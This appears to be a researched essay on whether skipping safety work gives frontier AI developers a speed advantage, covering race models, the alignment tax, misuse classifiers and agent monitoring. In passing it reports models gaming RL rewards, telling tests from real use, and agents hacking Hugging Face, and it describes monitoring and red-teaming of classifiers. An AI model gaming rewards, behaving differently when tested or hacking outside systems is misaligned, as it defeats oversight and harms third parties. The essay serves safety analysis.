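# Whether cutting safety corners gives an AI developer a speed advantage at the frontier

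## What the claim says and what counts as cutting corners

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete for customers, staff and money, and many researchers worry that the competition will produce systems that could cause a catastrophe if their makers handle them badly. One common argument is that the winner will probably have taken too little care, because safety work takes time and a company that skips some of it should finish sooner. If that is right, the industry's average level of care is a poor guide to the danger, because the company that matters most would be less careful than average.

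The selection claim is that the developer who reaches dangerous capability first tends to be less careful than the average competitor. This requires only that carelessness improve the odds of arriving first, so a careful company could still win, and the winner need not be the most reckless firm.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a recent version of the claim in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first." (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) They argue that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. They add that a 2020 survey found 72 research programmes, in 37 countries, that aimed at AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, and that the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.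 They conclude that some of those people will probably gamble with safety. The paper deals mainly with rivalry between the United States and China, and it takes the speed advantage from earlier work without measuring it.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the advantage is too small to matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the main US safety bills of 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1%. A country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could then train one about 9.8 times as large. On this view, safety measures might even help the US, since a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI will also keep out foreign spies. But the estimate covers only what lawmakers and campaigners were asking for, which may be much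 less than a cautious company would do voluntarily. It also concerns two countries with a wide gap in computing power, whereas rival companies may be much closer together.

Part of this disagreement comes from what people count as safety work. A company is careless, or cuts corners, to the extent that it skips, shortens or does badly the safety work a cautious developer would do. Finding a quicker way to run an equally good test is not careless, and neither is dropping a test that nobody learned anything from.

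### From raw data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the system after release. The stages overlap in practice, and a developer can do or skip safety work at each one.

Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They can filter out dangerous knowledge at this point or skip that work. The model then learns from the data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before pre-training starts, a careful company asks whether it is ready to handle the model it expects to get.

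The company also has to protect its model from theft, because anyone who copies the weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) has the model. Good security takes a long time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* a common view that AI companies are at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means holding off the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They think a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring a company to level four or five.

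Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever earns reward. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer, or on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. Developers use RL both to make models more capable and for alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its makers intend. Capable models often find ways to earn reward that nobody intended. A careful developer checks how the model earned its score, repairs the faulty tasks and trains again, while a hurried one accepts the score. Models in RL training may also take actions on computers, so careful training requires an isolated environment and a way to monitor what happens inside it.

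Developers alternate between RL training and testing until the model meets their specification. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Alignment tests measure how the model tends to behave. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) describes one alignment-testing tool, Petri, in which an "auditor" model leads the model under test through long, realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the exchange.

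A company can cut corners by skipping safety tests, giving testers three days for three weeks' work, or running tests too weak to find problems. Weak testing can be unintentional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A clean result may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test.

Developers can use a model internally before releasing it, and this internal deployment now includes AI research itself. Safety work at this stage means monitoring what the model does, limiting what it can access and checking what it produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that human review of code had become a bottleneck. A company that stopped reviewing code would presumably move faster for a while,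 but it would keep the errors that review would have caught. Outsiders would find this corner-cutting hard to detect because they see very little of how companies use their own models.

Release gives people outside the company access to a model, either through a product and a programming interface or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Release safeguards include filters that block harmful requests and answers. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models when they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards matter less once a company has published the weights, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the model. The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its availability to the public. A developer can shorten this lag by cutting tests or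 safeguards.

This order suits chatbots better than AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and use, and that pre-release tests do not predict their behaviour well. A careful developer of agents therefore still has much of the work to do after release.

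The decision to wait is a kind of safety work that can fall at any stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the ability to make this decision "capability restraint" and explain it with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, other AI research advances the frontier, and testing measures both. When the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold back. If it cannot or will not, its tests lose much of their value, because it will go ahead whatever the results.

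Waiting is also the safety measure that most visibly slows a developer down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some RL training in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic later delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### Selection, racing pressure and the unilateralist's curse

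Writers on AI risk often conflate the selection claim with two others. Rendall and colleagues state all three within a couple of pages, but each can be true while the others are false.

Racing pressure is the claim that competition makes every developer less careful than it would be alone. An early formal treatment is the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes it as showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a newer University of Chicago model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed as more firms enter the race. The summary of the underlying working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, adds that above a certain number of firms, all of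 them race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

Racing pressure can exist without selection. For example, two identical companies might each spend six months on safety work if they had no rival, but only one month when each fears the other. Both are then much less careful, but the winner is as careful as the loser. Strong racing pressure could even weaken selection by driving every company down to the same low level of care, leaving no differences in care to affect who wins.

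Selection can favor the least careful company even without racing pressure, when no company lowers its standards in response to a rival. Suppose five equally able companies do not know of one another. They agree about the risks but differ in how much risk they accept, so one spends a month on safety work and the others spend between three and nine months. The company that spends one month finishes first.

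The unilateralist's curse can arise without a race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can, acting alone, take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains a random error. The step goes ahead as soon as one member judges it worthwhile, so the most optimistic member decides.

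If each of N members has an independent chance p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and the members' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then goes wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes wrong is about 50% with four members and about 58% with five.

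Their historical example is the European rabbit in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced it. In 1859 one of them, the grazier Thomas Austin, decided that a few rabbits could do little harm and released them, and the animals went on to destroy large areas of farmland. One person with the means to act and a mistaken view of the consequences was enough to cause the damage. Austin was not racing anyone, and he did not get there first by skipping precautions that slowed other people down.

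A remedy for one of these problems may do little for another. Bostrom and colleagues suggest countering the unilateralist's curse by pooling information or deferring to the group's judgement, but this would not help against a rival who understands the danger and accepts it. An agreement to slow down could relieve racing pressure, but it might make selection worse if the least careful developers stayed outside it. Anthropic raises this worry, writing that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

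Rinehart argues that competition to release models has pushed the major developers, except Elon Musk's xAI, to build better alignment tools. If true, this is evidence against the claim about racing pressure but not against the selection claim, because a company that stayed careless while its rivals improved might gain more time on them than before.

### Four premises

The selection claim depends on four premises. If any of them is false, carelessness may still be dangerous, but it does not reliably make a developer faster.

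1. Safety work costs time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this for granted, treating investment in safety testing as something that slows a developer's own progress. The relevant quantity is the speed cost, which is the calendar time by which a piece of safety work delays a stated milestone. For the selection claim the milestone is the first model with dangerous capabilities. Money is a poor substitute for this measure: a costly test may delay nothing if other work continues meanwhile, and a cheap one may hold up a whole company while it waits for the answer. Safety work can also cause delay indirectly, by using chips and engineers that would otherwise go to making models more capable.

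2. Developers differ enough in care for that time to decide the order. Suppose that one company spends ten weeks on work that delays the milestone and its rival spends two. The rival gains eight weeks. That settles the race if the two were otherwise level, but it changes nothing if the careful company was five months ahead because it had more chips or better researchers. So differences in care have to be large compared with all the other differences between developers.

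3. Carelessness does not bring lower competence. The argument pictures two companies that are alike except that one skips the safety work. Real organisations may not divide so neatly, and the habits that lead a company to neglect a safety test might also lead it to miss a fault in a training run. Careful companies might also hire better people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where Amodei writes that responsible practices attract talented staff and that rivals then copy those practices. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

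4. The penalties for carelessness do not arrive before the finish. An accident can interrupt a developer's work directly. It can also bring a backlash, meaning costs that regulators, courts, customers or staff impose on a developer after a safety failure. A company that saves eight weeks on testing and then loses twelve to an investigation has gained nothing, provided that the investigation comes while the race is still on. If the failure stays hidden until the company has reached dangerous capability, or if nobody reacts until then, the eight weeks still count.

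## How a race could select the least careful developer

Whether the four premises together mean that a race selects the least careful developer depends on how large each effect is and on how developers decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (journal version 2016), gives the best-known formal model of that decision. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints, and they cite other works for the claim about who wins the race. That is a fair use of the report, because the least careful team does not win in its model.

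### The model

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes as how quickly the team could build the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

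The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 2, the most capable team possible can take every precaution and still beat a reckless team whose capability is below 1. If µ is 0.1, teams differ so little in capability that one can overtake almost any other by dropping a few precautions.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is therefore worth as much to a team as its own when e = 0, and is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

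A team with no rivals would choose total safety, since it would win anyway and skipping precautions would only add risk. For teams with rivals, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival wins, a difference of es, so the expected gain is ε·es/µ. But the team also runs an extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

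If each team knows only its own capability x, its equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions. A weak team rarely wins, so its own lack of safety rarely harms it, and a small cut in precautions raises its low chance of winning by a large proportion.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the top two teams. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff would also be below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety to s = Δ/e, where these two amounts are equal. Above that level, the runner-up could do better by overtaking.

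In every case, safety is capped at 1. The table below shows the risks averaged over all possible random assignments of capability. The last two columns use µ = 2 and e = 0.5.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Five teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en | 20% | 0% |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] | 44% | 19% |
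| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] | 45% | 23% |

Bova and colleagues treat the two-team version as a typical competition, neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three rows, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5, the risk then falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

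### Who wins in equilibrium

These equilibria strongly support the claim that racing pushes developers to cut safety corners, but none of them supports the claim that a race selects the least careful developer, and two are evidence against it.

Suppose five teams have capabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, with µ still at 2 and e at 0.5. If they know nothing about capabilities, all five choose a safety level of 0.8, so the most capable team wins and is as careful as the others.

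If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at a third of that capability. The weakest team chooses 0.1 and the strongest 0.6. Their scores are 0.2 and 1.2, with the other three in between, so the most capable team wins and is also the most careful. Armstrong and colleagues state that under private information the team with the highest capability "always wins", and in their formula safety rises with capability until it reaches 1. Across all possible draws for five teams, the average team has a safety level of 0.33 and the average winner 0.56. Judging the danger from the average team would therefore overestimate it, whereas the selection claim predicts an underestimate.

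With public information, the team with a capability of 1.8 leads the 1.4 team by 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8. It doesn't choose a higher level because the 1.4 team could then overtake it, provided that team is willing to lower its own safety level to 0.4. The most capable team wins again, with twice the safety level of its closest challenger.

Armstrong and colleagues write in their conclusion that "teams of AI designers can get ahead by skimping on safety". One team could, if the rest stood still. In equilibrium they all respond, and they finish in the order in which their capabilities would have put them anyway. (The newer model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is also about how much competition speeds up every lab.)

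The model's rule for winning may be too strict, since the slightest edge in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* revises the model so that luck also affects who wins. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Publishing capabilities can increase or reduce the danger, and it reduces it when rivals learn that they are far apart and so compete less. But luck does not much change how the race selects for care. It lets a weak and careless team win now and then, which brings the typical winner closer to average care. It would not push the winner below average as long as abler teams were more careful and still won more often.

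### What selection needs

The model leaves out teams that differ in care for reasons unrelated to their capability. Suppose the 1.4 team does not believe in the danger and takes no precautions, while the others keep their precautions at 0.8. It wins with a score of 1.4, against 1.0 for the strongest team. If the 0.6 team were the one that disbelieved, it would score 0.6 and lose.

Such differences in care could come from beliefs about the risk, from the values of founders and staff, or from how badly a team wants to win. Armstrong and colleagues mention letting enmity differ between teams as a possible refinement but do not work it out. A team that minded losing more than its equally able rivals did would presumably choose less safety and win more often.

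But developers with different preferences may still behave the same way. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players that each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve a player's odds in the competition, but if any player loosens them past some unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival gains nothing from the extra strictness, because that rival already determines the risk for everyone. The stricter player can match the rival and improve its odds without adding danger. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which no player randomises), all players therefore choose the same restrictions, even if some want to win far more than others.

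The most reckless player still matters a great deal in this model, because its preferences alone determine which common level can be an equilibrium. In Polborn's numerical example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize. With two players, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7% if greater strength gives a moderate advantage, and about 42% if it gives a large one. Yet the reckless player is no more likely to win than the cautious one, because the cautious one drops to the same level.

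The two models disagree about what a developer's own caution achieves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, so a careful team protects itself and everyone else whenever it wins. In Polborn's model, caution does no good while any other developer is less careful, so a developer that sees its situation this way has little reason to stay careful alone. Actual differences in care are more likely to last if developers also have reasons of their own to be careful, such as customers who demand reliability or staff who would otherwise leave. Polborn notes that differences could also arise if pushing the technology further takes money or effort, because players who care much less about winning may stop earlier. The players keenest to win would then have the strongest technology and the best odds, so the race would again select for the least careful developer.

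### A selection condition

A simple calculation with invented inputs illustrates how large the lasting differences in care between developers must be for a race to select the least careful one. It treats each developer's level of care as fixed.

Let a developer's head start, measured in months, be

H = A + bK.

A is the developer's ability and resources, expressed as how many months ahead of an average developer it would be if both took equal care. Better researchers, more chips and better data all raise it. K is carelessness, on any scale where a higher number means the developer skips more safety work. b is the calendar time saved per unit of carelessness, minus any time lost before the finish to accidents or backlash. The developer with the largest H arrives first.

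Because the scale for K is arbitrary, b means little until it is multiplied by sd(K), the standard deviation of K, which measures how widely developers are spread. The product is the number of months a developer saves if it is one standard deviation less careful than average. It is small if safety work takes little time on the critical path (the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date) or if developers all take similar care.

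It should be compared with sd(A), the spread in arrival dates that would remain if all developers were equally careful. If sd(A) were six months, the first of five developers would typically lead the second by about four months.

The last quantity is r, the correlation between A and K. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether careless developers tend to be more or less able than careful ones. It is negative if sloppy safety work goes with sloppy engineering, or if good researchers prefer careful employers. It is positive if the developers with the most money and chips also take the least care.

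If A and K follow normal distributions (jointly, so that H is normal as well), the correlation between head start and carelessness is

corr(H, K) = [b·sd(K) + r·sd(A)] / sd(H),

where sd(H)² = sd(A)² + [b·sd(K)]² + 2r·sd(A)·b·sd(K).

The rest follows from a statistical result that Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits to David and Galambos. Draw several pairs of correlated normal quantities and pick the pair in which the first quantity is largest. The second quantity in that pair will on average lie above its mean by the correlation times the expected maximum of the first, with both quantities measured in standard deviations. Here the first quantity is the head start and the second is carelessness, so

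winner's expected carelessness = corr(H, K) × expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

The expected maximum is 0.564 for two developers, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten. It is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator of the correlation. The winner tends to be less careful than average only if

b·sd(K) + r·sd(A) > 0.

In words, the time saved by carelessness must outweigh whatever ability careless developers tend to lack.

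### Three worked cases

Suppose there are five developers and sd(A) is six months. The last column gives the chance that the winner is less careful than average, which would be 50% without selection.

| Case | b·sd(K) | r | corr(H, K) | Winner's carelessness, in standard deviations | Chance that the winner is less careful than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness saves little time | 1 month | 0 | 0.16 | +0.19 | 58% |
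| Carelessness saves much time | 6 months | 0 | 0.71 | +0.82 | 83% |
| Carelessness saves little time, and careless developers are less able | 1 month | −0.3 | −0.14 | −0.16 | 44% |

When carelessness saves only a month, the race selects for it weakly. Ability puts the typical winner about seven months ahead of an average developer, and carelessness adds about six days. The winner is only slightly more likely to come from the less careful half of developers than from the more careful half.

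If carelessness saves six months, it matters as much as ability, and each contributes about five months to the typical winner's lead. This is the case that the common argument assumes. Even so, the winner would be more careful than average in about one race in six.

In the case with r = −0.3, a small negative correlation is enough to reverse a weak effect. Every developer would still finish sooner by skipping safety work, all else being equal. But the careless ones are somewhat less able on average, and this delays them by 1.8 months (0.3 × 6), more than the one month they save. The break-even point is r = −1/6, a correlation that would be hard to notice in practice. When b·sd(K) is six months, only a correlation of −1 would cancel the advantage.

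The condition also implies that a race can favor careless developers even when carelessness saves no time. In that case, if abler developers tend to be less careful (r = +0.3), the winner's expected carelessness is +0.35, almost twice as much as when carelessness saves a month. A careless company's lead is therefore not evidence that cutting corners put it there. A careful company could likewise be in the lead even though safety work slows it down.

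The model of Armstrong and colleagues fits the same pattern. In it, b is 1 by definition, A is capability, and K is 1 − s, where s is safety. When teams know nothing about capabilities, they all choose the same safety, so sd(K) is zero and the race can't select for carelessness. When each team knows its own capability, carelessness falls linearly as capability rises, as long as safety stays below 1, so r is −1. With five teams and e = 0.5, b·sd(K) is a third of sd(A), and the sum is negative. Capabilities in the model are not normally distributed, but the negative sign agrees with its result that the most careful team wins.

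### Limits of the calculation

The formula gives an average over many imagined races, but there will be only one real race, among a handful of companies. In the case where carelessness saves a month, the winner's carelessness has a standard deviation of about 0.99, almost the same as for a developer picked at random. The small number of companies also makes r hard to measure. With five developers, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the data could not detect one as weak as the break-even value of −1/6. Evidence about r has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of other industries.

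Real developers need not follow a normal distribution either. One company might have so much more computing power than the rest that differences in carelessness don't affect who wins. Carelessness also has an upper limit, which a company reaches when it does no safety work at all.

A single value of b is also a simplification. The first shortcuts a developer takes may save weeks while later ones save hours, and some may lose time by letting faults through. Race models usually assume a fixed value for b. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, an unsafe move advances a company 1.5 steps and a safe move one step. Anyone estimating b and r together also has to avoid double counting. If neglected testing leads to a failed training run, the lost weeks can be counted as a lower b or a more negative r, but not both.

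The most doubtful assumption is that a developer's care stays the same throughout the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which measured risk preferences did not predict who would act unsafely, but race position did seem to matter. If developers cut corners because they are behind, carelessness will be most common among those with a low A. That makes r negative, and the leader will look careful as long as it feels secure in its lead.

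If a developer's level of care can change during the race, K also stands for two things. The developer's speed depends on how much safety work it has skipped over the whole race, but the danger depends on how careful it is when it reaches dangerous capability. A company could save months by neglecting safety for two years, then use part of its lead to take precautions just before the end. Another could be careful for years, then drop its standards in the last few weeks because a rival was catching up.

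## What safety work costs in computing power and model performance

Outsiders can rarely observe how much time a developer saves by cutting safety corners. But developers and researchers publish how much computing power safety measures use and how much they lower test scores, and a simple growth model can convert some of these figures into months of delay.

The alignment tax is the extra computing power or money a safer AI system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with a less safe equivalent. Safety work takes chips and staff away from capability work, and it can also make a model worse at its tasks. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, helped popularise the term in a 2019 talk, where he separated the problem of reducing the tax from that of getting developers to accept it.

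### Monitoring and misuse filters

The most recent compute figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the overhead of monitoring AI agents at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than training it. OpenAI extended its monitoring to far more of its research after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Detectors now read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

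The 20% figure applies only to RL training and evaluations in which models use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all tool-using inference with the stronger GPT-6 Astra. The rule does not cover pre-training. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research. In September the company also began to monitor customers' tool-using inference with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no number.

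Misuse classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests and answers (chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), now need much less computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% if the system screens traffic to the Claude Opus 4 model. The company's earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7%.

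*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves computing power by first screening every exchange with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a separate classifier model. In the paper's example, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

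In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, the new system's probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first version had raised refusals by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The new system uses less computing power and was also harder to break. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, a quarter of the earlier system's rate.

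A developer that went without such classifiers in early 2025 avoided an increase of almost 25% in its inference compute, but a year later it would have avoided an increase of only about 1%. OpenAI's monitoring might also come to need less compute, although its initial screening already uses little and its task is harder. It must assess long sequences of actions for many kinds of bad behaviour, while the classifiers only have to detect a narrow range of subjects.

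### Performance lost in safety training

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning formally. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax so that safety training "will inevitably" reduce general performance. That definition is worse because it assumes the reduction instead of leaving it to be measured.

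People outside the companies cannot easily measure the alignment tax at the frontier. OpenAI reports that Astra is both more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, after alignment improvements that ranged from the pre-training data to the grading of RL tasks. So a developer can improve both at once. But comparing Astra with its predecessor does not measure the tax, which is the difference between Astra and an otherwise identical model trained without those improvements.

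Researchers can make the comparison on smaller open models, where much of the loss seems avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the idea that the loss arises because people or other models usually write the safety examples, and training on them pulls the target model away from its own way of reasoning. The proposed method rewrites the examples to resemble what the target model would produce. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the R1-ACT dataset, with no loss of safety. Reasoning also suffered more the further the data lay from the model's own output, which fits this explanation. Both percentages compare two ways of doing safety training, so they don't show that the model reasoned better than it did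 before safety training.

*SAVeR²* tries to avoid the loss with reinforcement learning. The developer first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then picks training tasks of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model on several criteria that a program can check.

Ordinary fine-tuning for safety can severely damage a model's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on examples of safe behaviour. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 7.09% with a dataset called SafeChain and by 30.91% with DirectRefusal, though DirectRefusal also improved safety more. Two other models lost about 15 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, after training on DirectRefusal.

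A company would be unlikely to release a model that had lost that much performance. These experiments also added safety training after the model had already learned to reason, whereas a frontier developer can include it throughout training. The 31% loss is therefore better read as the effect of a crude method than as an estimate of what careful developers lose.

According to the 2025 survey, the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax found that training early language models on human feedback also made them worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

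### Readable reasoning and the possibility of a negative tax

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and monitors can read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that competition gives developers a reason to abandon readable reasoning. Ordinary language constrains a model's reasoning, and a model that reasoned in internal numbers instead might be more efficient and more capable. They know of no confirmed case of a frontier model that reasons this way. But OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models' and released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman think that most frontier developers value readable reasoning, but that each may hesitate to give up efficiency or capability for it without knowing that its competitors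 will do the same.

A developer that keeps its model reasoning in text gives up whatever performance it could gain by dropping text, and there seems to be no public estimate of that gain. The closest experiment tested a weaker requirement, that the reasoning stay in one language. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for meeting this requirement. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse at coding. The loss was small, but both versions still reasoned in text, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a developer would gain by dropping text altogether.

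Some safety techniques might raise performance, which would make the tax negative. Training for readable reasoning is a useful test of this, because reasoning that others can follow might also contain fewer mistakes. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trains a model to produce reasoning that several other models, called listeners, can follow. The aim is faithfulness, meaning that the model reaches its answer through the reasoning it writes.

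Training for faithfulness alone raised readability scores by an average of 1.5 points over the original model, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1. The full method, which trains for both, scored 94.1 for readability and also improved accuracy, though the accuracy gain disappeared when the researchers used a single listener. In this experiment, then, the full method improved performance relative to the original model. But a careless rival could spend the same training effort on correct answers alone, so the fair comparison is with the model that training would produce. The listeners also use compute during training.

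*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is less encouraging. It found a weak and inconsistent relationship between how well models reason and how easy they are to monitor. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other fields. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in coding. One model trained to follow instructions became highly monitorable but performed substantially worse. Readable reasoning can therefore come with better performance, but a developer cannot count on it.

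Even if a safety technique reliably improved performance (a negative tax), it would not put careful developers ahead for long. A company that cared nothing for safety would adopt it for the performance, just as it might adopt a technique that increased sales by making its product more reliable. The selection claim therefore depends on the safety measures that a purely self-interested developer would skip.

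### How much developers spend on safety

Current figures for safety's share of staff or compute are scarce. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a scenario in which a developer puts 5% of its compute into safety research, 50% into capability research and 45% into serving customers. Public targets have been much higher. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over four years.

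A pledge of that kind becomes a smaller share of a company's computing capacity as the company grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. If the company had secured about the 2023 amount when it made the pledge, a fifth of that would be just over 1% of its 2025 capacity.

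There is better evidence for the 50% that Gan assigns to capability research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference. The share may be higher elsewhere. Gan reports that, in one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers.

The nearest substitute for data on staff time is a count of publications. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other. The result is a weak guide to how researchers spend their time. Google DeepMind's titles come from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from blog posts on their websites. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep capability research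 secret, which would make safety's share of research look larger than it is.

### From compute to months

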